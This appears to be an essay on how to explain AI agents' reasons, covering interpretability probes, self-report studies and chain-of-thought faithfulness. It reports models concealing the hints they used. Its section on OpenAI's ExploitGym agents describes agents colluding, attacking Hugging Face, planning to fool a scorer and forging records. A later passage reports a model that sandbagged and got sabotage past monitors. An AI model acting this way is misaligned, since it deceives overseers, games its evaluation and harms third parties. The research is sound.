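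The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the agent's internal activity. For each square of the grid, the probes predicted from which direction the agent would later step onto it and in which direction it would later push a box off it. Together, the predictions form a map of a future route. The researchers found that the network extended and revised these maps as it computed, in a way that resembled a search from both ends of the route. When they altered the activity to correspond to a different route, they could make the agent take that route. These plans also appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to do better when it had extra time to compute.

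Butlin suggests that only systems that search ahead with a model act for reasons. The Sokoban agent would seem not to qualify based on its training method, but it may qualify if it has learned to form and evaluate plans internally. Knowing which learning algorithm its developers used is not enough to tell whether it does.

As with LeNet, the evidence that the agent uses the information comes from the interventions. But the researchers had to guess in advance what a plan in Sokoban would consist of. That is fairly easy for a grid with boxes, and it is less clear what to look for in a car with a camera or in a language model.

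### Two answers about one red sign

A hypothetical case shows how two of these methods can disagree. A delivery car has learned through rewards to stop at red signs, which appear only at junctions in its town. An engineer asks why it just stopped at one of these signs.

She first builds a policy graph from recorded journeys and proposes the desire "enter the junction while it is clear". In the records, the car stops at 90% of red signs and rolls on at the rest. It goes on to enter a clear junction with probability 0.98 after stopping and 0.50 after rolling on. The strength of the intention as the car approaches a sign is therefore 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.932. Stopping raises this by 0.048, and rolling on lowers it by 0.432. According to this method, the car stopped in order to enter a clear junction.

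She then calculates the reasons vector of a unit inside the network that feeds into the brakes, using four equally likely scenes:

| Scene | Activation |
|---|---|
| Red sign, traffic crossing | 2.0 |
| Red sign, no traffic | 1.8 |
| No sign, traffic crossing | −1.9 |
| No sign, no traffic | −2.1 |

The unit supports "there is a red sign" with strength 1.95 and "traffic is crossing" with strength 0.10. When she reverses its activation at a red sign, the car drives on. According to this method, the car stopped because there was a red sign.

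Both answers could be right, since a human driver may stop because of a sign and also in order to cross safely. But if the car responds to nothing except the sign, it isn't stopping in order to cross safely, even though that is the usual result. The engineer can separate the possibilities with two kinds of junction that the records don't contain:

| Test | If it stops only to cross safely | If it responds only to the sign |
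|---|---|---|
| Red sign, but barriers keep all traffic out of the junction | Drives on | Stops |
| Traffic crossing, but no sign | Stops | Drives on |

The first test is Ward's, because the barriers guarantee that the junction is clear whatever the car does. The second is necessary because a car that has never encountered barriers might stop at the sign only because it hasn't learned what they mean. The reasons vector doesn't settle the second test, because it describes only one unit, and the car may have other units that apply the brakes when traffic is crossing.

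If the car stops at the barriers but drives into the traffic in a simulator, the policy graph was wrong about what the car was trying to do. Safe crossings may still explain why training produced the habit, which would make them part of what Dretske calls the structuring cause. If the car stops in both tests, the engineer can't yet tell whether it responds to signs and traffic separately or failed to understand the barriers. She could then look inside the network for a state that predicts whether another car will cross its path, as Bush and colleagues looked for future moves, and change that state while leaving the sign in view. If the car then drives on, the predicted traffic was part of its reason for stopping.

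Even so, she chose the word "red" in her explanation. If every red sign in the town is octagonal and no other sign is, then "there is a red sign" and "there is an octagonal sign" are true in the same recorded scenes. The reasons method treats them as one proposition and so gives them the same strength, and the policy graph would be identical under either description. To choose between the words, she would have to show the car a round red sign and a blue octagonal one.

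## What an agent's own account of its reasons is worth

An engineer could ask a human driver whether the colour or the shape of a sign made her stop, but the driver might not know. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave reasons for this doubt in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by qualities such as the knit, and nobody mentioned the position. When the experimenters suggested it, nearly all of them denied that it could have mattered.

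In another study from that year, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked people to judge a job applicant and varied five facts about her, such as whether she had been in a car accident. People were mostly wrong about which facts had influenced them, but their answers matched the guesses of outsiders who knew only what kinds of facts were involved. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves as an onlooker would, by working out what would plausibly cause such behaviour. Such an explanation is right whenever the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

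### Three kinds of account

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. The model reads this text as it continues, so the text can be one of the causes of the answer. An explanation that a model gives after answering comes too late to have caused the answer. A second model can also explain what the first one did, which puts the second model in the position of Nisbett's outsiders.

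In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) used a second model to explain agents' actions in a simulated search-and-rescue task. They trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to copy a policy's actions. For each action, they gave a language model the questions and answers that led to it in the tree and asked for an explanation. Some of their agents explored every room before clearing any rubble. When this strategy and a more impatient one called for the same move, the explanations identified the agent's strategy 90% of the time and its exact goal 35% of the time. Given no information about the policy, the model never identified the strategy, because it tended to assume that agents clear rubble as soon as they find it. Each of these figures comes from only 20 explanations.

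The tree corrected a plausible guess about the strategy. But it only reproduces the policy's actions, and the policy may be responding to something that isn't in the tree.

### Changing a factor and checking the account

The stocking study already contains the standard test of whether an account is faithful, meaning that it cites what in fact produced the behaviour. An experimenter changes one factor, checks whether the behaviour changes, and then checks whether the account mentions the factor:

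| | Account cites the factor | Account leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes | Faithful on this point | Omits a cause |
| Behaviour stays the same | Cites something that didn't matter | Faithful on this point |

The shoppers' accounts failed in both ways, since they left out the position and cited differences in quality that didn't exist.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, applied the test to chains of thought. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A, or a file that appears to contain the answer key. When the hint switched a model to the suggested answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using it. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. They also trained a model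 in six settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested ordinary content instead of planted hints. They used a language model to pick out the concepts in a question, such as a person's race or a patient's symptom, and to rewrite the question with one of them changed. They then estimated how much each concept affected the answer and compared that with how often the explanations treated it as important. Some explanations left out the influence of social bias, and some medical ones were misleading about which evidence had mattered. The older GPT-3.5 gave more faithful explanations than the more capable GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

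*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, questions whether existing tests suit self-explanations at all. A language model can give different answers and explanations each time it is asked the same question, so the paper argues that a single run isn't decisive evidence of faithfulness. An experimenter has to repeat both versions of a question many times. Asking for an explanation can also make a model worse at the task, in which case the behaviour it explains is not quite the same as its behaviour when no explanation is requested.

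### Whether explanations help predict behaviour

Another drawback of testing with hints is that newer models follow them less often. If a hint doesn't change the answer, the experimenter learns nothing about whether the model would have admitted using it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. This is much the same as the fourth test for contrastive explanations.

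In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar patient from the same dataset, who differs in at most two features, and predicts the first model's decision. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

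(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases, and used five models as predictors. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model tested, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which gave scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. The results were similar when the predictors received chains of thought instead. They varied much more by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

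Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. In most other tasks, though, socially sensitive features did not make misleading explanations more likely. In income prediction, education and occupation did, while race, sex and age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant information and were not hiding bias.

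To find out whether a model has any advantage over an outsider in explaining itself, they replaced its explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Score with the model's own explanation | Score with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
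| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Nisbett and Bellows mostly found no such advantage for people. The models' advantage was small, though, and another model's explanations gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Most of what makes these explanations useful may therefore be plausible guesswork that happens to be right.

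These results are compatible with those of Chen's team, because an explanation can help predict behaviour in most ordinary cases and still leave out an embarrassing influence. Mayne and colleagues point out that their score is an average and that their models had no clear incentive to misreport. An explanation can also predict behaviour without identifying its cause. In the delivery car's town, "it stops at red signs" predicts the car's behaviour perfectly even if the car responds only to the signs' shape.

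### Training an agent to rely on its own account

A chain of thought can affect what a model does, but it is not guaranteed to. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) describes an early attempt to train an agent so that its account of itself affects its behaviour. The paper calls an account *correlationally faithful* if the agent behaves as the account would suggest, and *causally faithful* if the behaviour changes to match when an experimenter changes the account.

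The agent moves around a simulated building with a central room and four others, each of which contains a duck. Every duck has one of four made-up names, such as "dax" or "kleeg". The agent is told to find, for example, the kleeg, and earns a reward if it touches the right duck. It then returns to the centre for a new instruction. Each time, there is a 10% chance that the names get shuffled, so the agent has to remember what it has found and update its memory.

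The simplest way to get an account is to train an extra part of the network, a *decoder*, to read the agent's memory and report where each duck is. The reports matched what the agent did next fairly well. But the agent didn't receive the decoder's output, so changing a report couldn't affect what it did. Feeding the reports back into the agent barely helped. If the memory already records that the kleeg is in the green room, a report with the same content adds no information, so training doesn't teach the agent to use it.

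Causal self-talk makes the message necessary by resetting the agent's memory, at random moments in training, to its state at the start of the episode. Only the latest message remains. An agent that ignores the message then has to search for the kleeg again, while one that uses it can go straight to the green room. Roy and colleagues also tried two versions that work on recorded episodes. One trains the agent to reconstruct its lost memory from the message, and the other trains it to act as it would have with its memory intact.

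All three versions made the accounts much more causally faithful when the message was a simple code for the four locations. When it was a sentence about one duck, learning by reward worked best, imitating the original behaviour worked moderately well, and reconstructing the memory hardly worked. Experimenters could also steer the agent by giving it a message with the correct locations.

Changing a message in these tests required erasing the agent's memory, so the tests don't show that the agent relied on its messages while its memory was intact. The messages also described only where the ducks were, not what the agent was trying to do.

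The comparison helps explain Chen's results. A chain of thought is like a report fed back to an agent that still has its memory. The model still has the whole question, including the hint, in its input, so it can reach the answer without using the reasons it has written down.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let a contractor from Redwood Research and staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, examine the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including their chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*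 (2026) addresses, among other things, why the agents acted as they did.

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than by the more obvious motive of getting the answers to the tasks. The agents discussed at length, in their chains of thought and messages, how they might fool the scorer. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible by the permitted method, so they had little reason to look for legitimate solutions.

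The other main evidence doesn't depend on the agents' explanations of the attack. Within hours of setting up their main message board, and more than two days before the attack, they had found a method that gave the correct answer to any of the tasks. If they had wanted only the answers, they could have submitted them and stopped. Ward's test of intention, which guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent still acts, supports the same conclusion, although nobody had planned the experiment. The agents kept going because they mistakenly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so their motivating reason was a supposed obstacle, much like the supposed infidelity that motivated Othello.

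That explains why the group wanted information from Hugging Face, but not why each agent joined in. METR reports that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and they were inclined to help their peers. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in some situations, which could explain why they joined, but METR didn't have the remit to investigate this.

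METR gives several reasons for caution about its findings:

- There was far too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model.
- These analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR couldn't rule out that they were deceptive.
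- Most transcripts had small gaps, and about 7% contained false records that the agents had created while testing ways to mislead the scorer.
- The investigators couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents.

The last point prevented the most direct test. In a simulation, an experimenter could tell new copies of the agents that the scorer checks only the answer. If METR is right about the motive, the copies should submit the answer and leave everything else alone.

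The agents put great effort into disguising their recorded actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, which would also have given them away. This makes their chains of thought more credible. METR isn't sure why the agents left their reasoning undisguised, but suggests they may have learned not to worry about scorers reading it, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

Later models may not leave such informative records. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors.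 OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning and reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade detection, so it shows what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. Still, an investigator learns less from finding nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning than from finding nothing suspicious in Sol's.

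### Explaining decisions by beliefs and desires

METR explains the attack by what the agents believed and what they were trying to achieve. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends such explanations for networks that make predictions about people, such as how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. He argues that they are often enough to assess whether a decision was justified, provided they also let people predict the system's behaviour. We accept explanations of this kind from judges and officials, although nobody can trace their decisions through their brains. Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more of a machine that takes over an official's job.

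He takes Dennett's intentional stance towards such networks. One of his examples is a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" is short, predicts what the network will do with other photographs, and shows that its reason was bad, so people can reject the decision without knowing anything about the network's parameters.

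One of Zerilli's supporting claims is that these systems aren't sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives, so we can take their "reasons" at face value. That is reasonable for a network that outputs only a risk score, but not for agents that tried to make their answers look legitimate, or for a model that can hide that it is failing on purpose when told to. With these systems, an investigator also has to check whether the stated reasons are given in good faith.

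He is also willing to accept an explanation that cites the wrong cause. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, but never receives a person's race. He grants that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading but thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. It might be valuable to someone studying unequal treatment. But a prisoner who wants to know what raised his score needs a cause, and race isn't one, because changing only his race would leave the score unchanged.

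Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that explanations by reasons are available for automated decisions, or that it even makes sense to ask for them. Suppose a bank's system turns down a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The applicant may reasonably ask why this matters. A loan history might indicate how responsibly someone uses credit, or it might matter only because it correlates with wealth, which would arguably be less fair. Taylor argues that we may need to know why this factor counted to judge the decision. She compares asking a machine for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. The company that uses the machine may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret.

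The choice may not be so stark, because part of the applicant's question is about what Dretske calls the structuring cause. Investigators could check the training data to see whether loan history still predicted repayment among equally rich borrowers. This could show why training gave the factor its weight, even if the system has no reasons of its own.

Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, we can object without knowing why it does so. She admits it is unclear how well outcomes can serve all the purposes of an explanation, such as helping a rejected applicant decide what to do next. We can also observe outcomes only for cases that have already occurred, so the wolf network's results could look perfect until someone showed it a husky in the snow.
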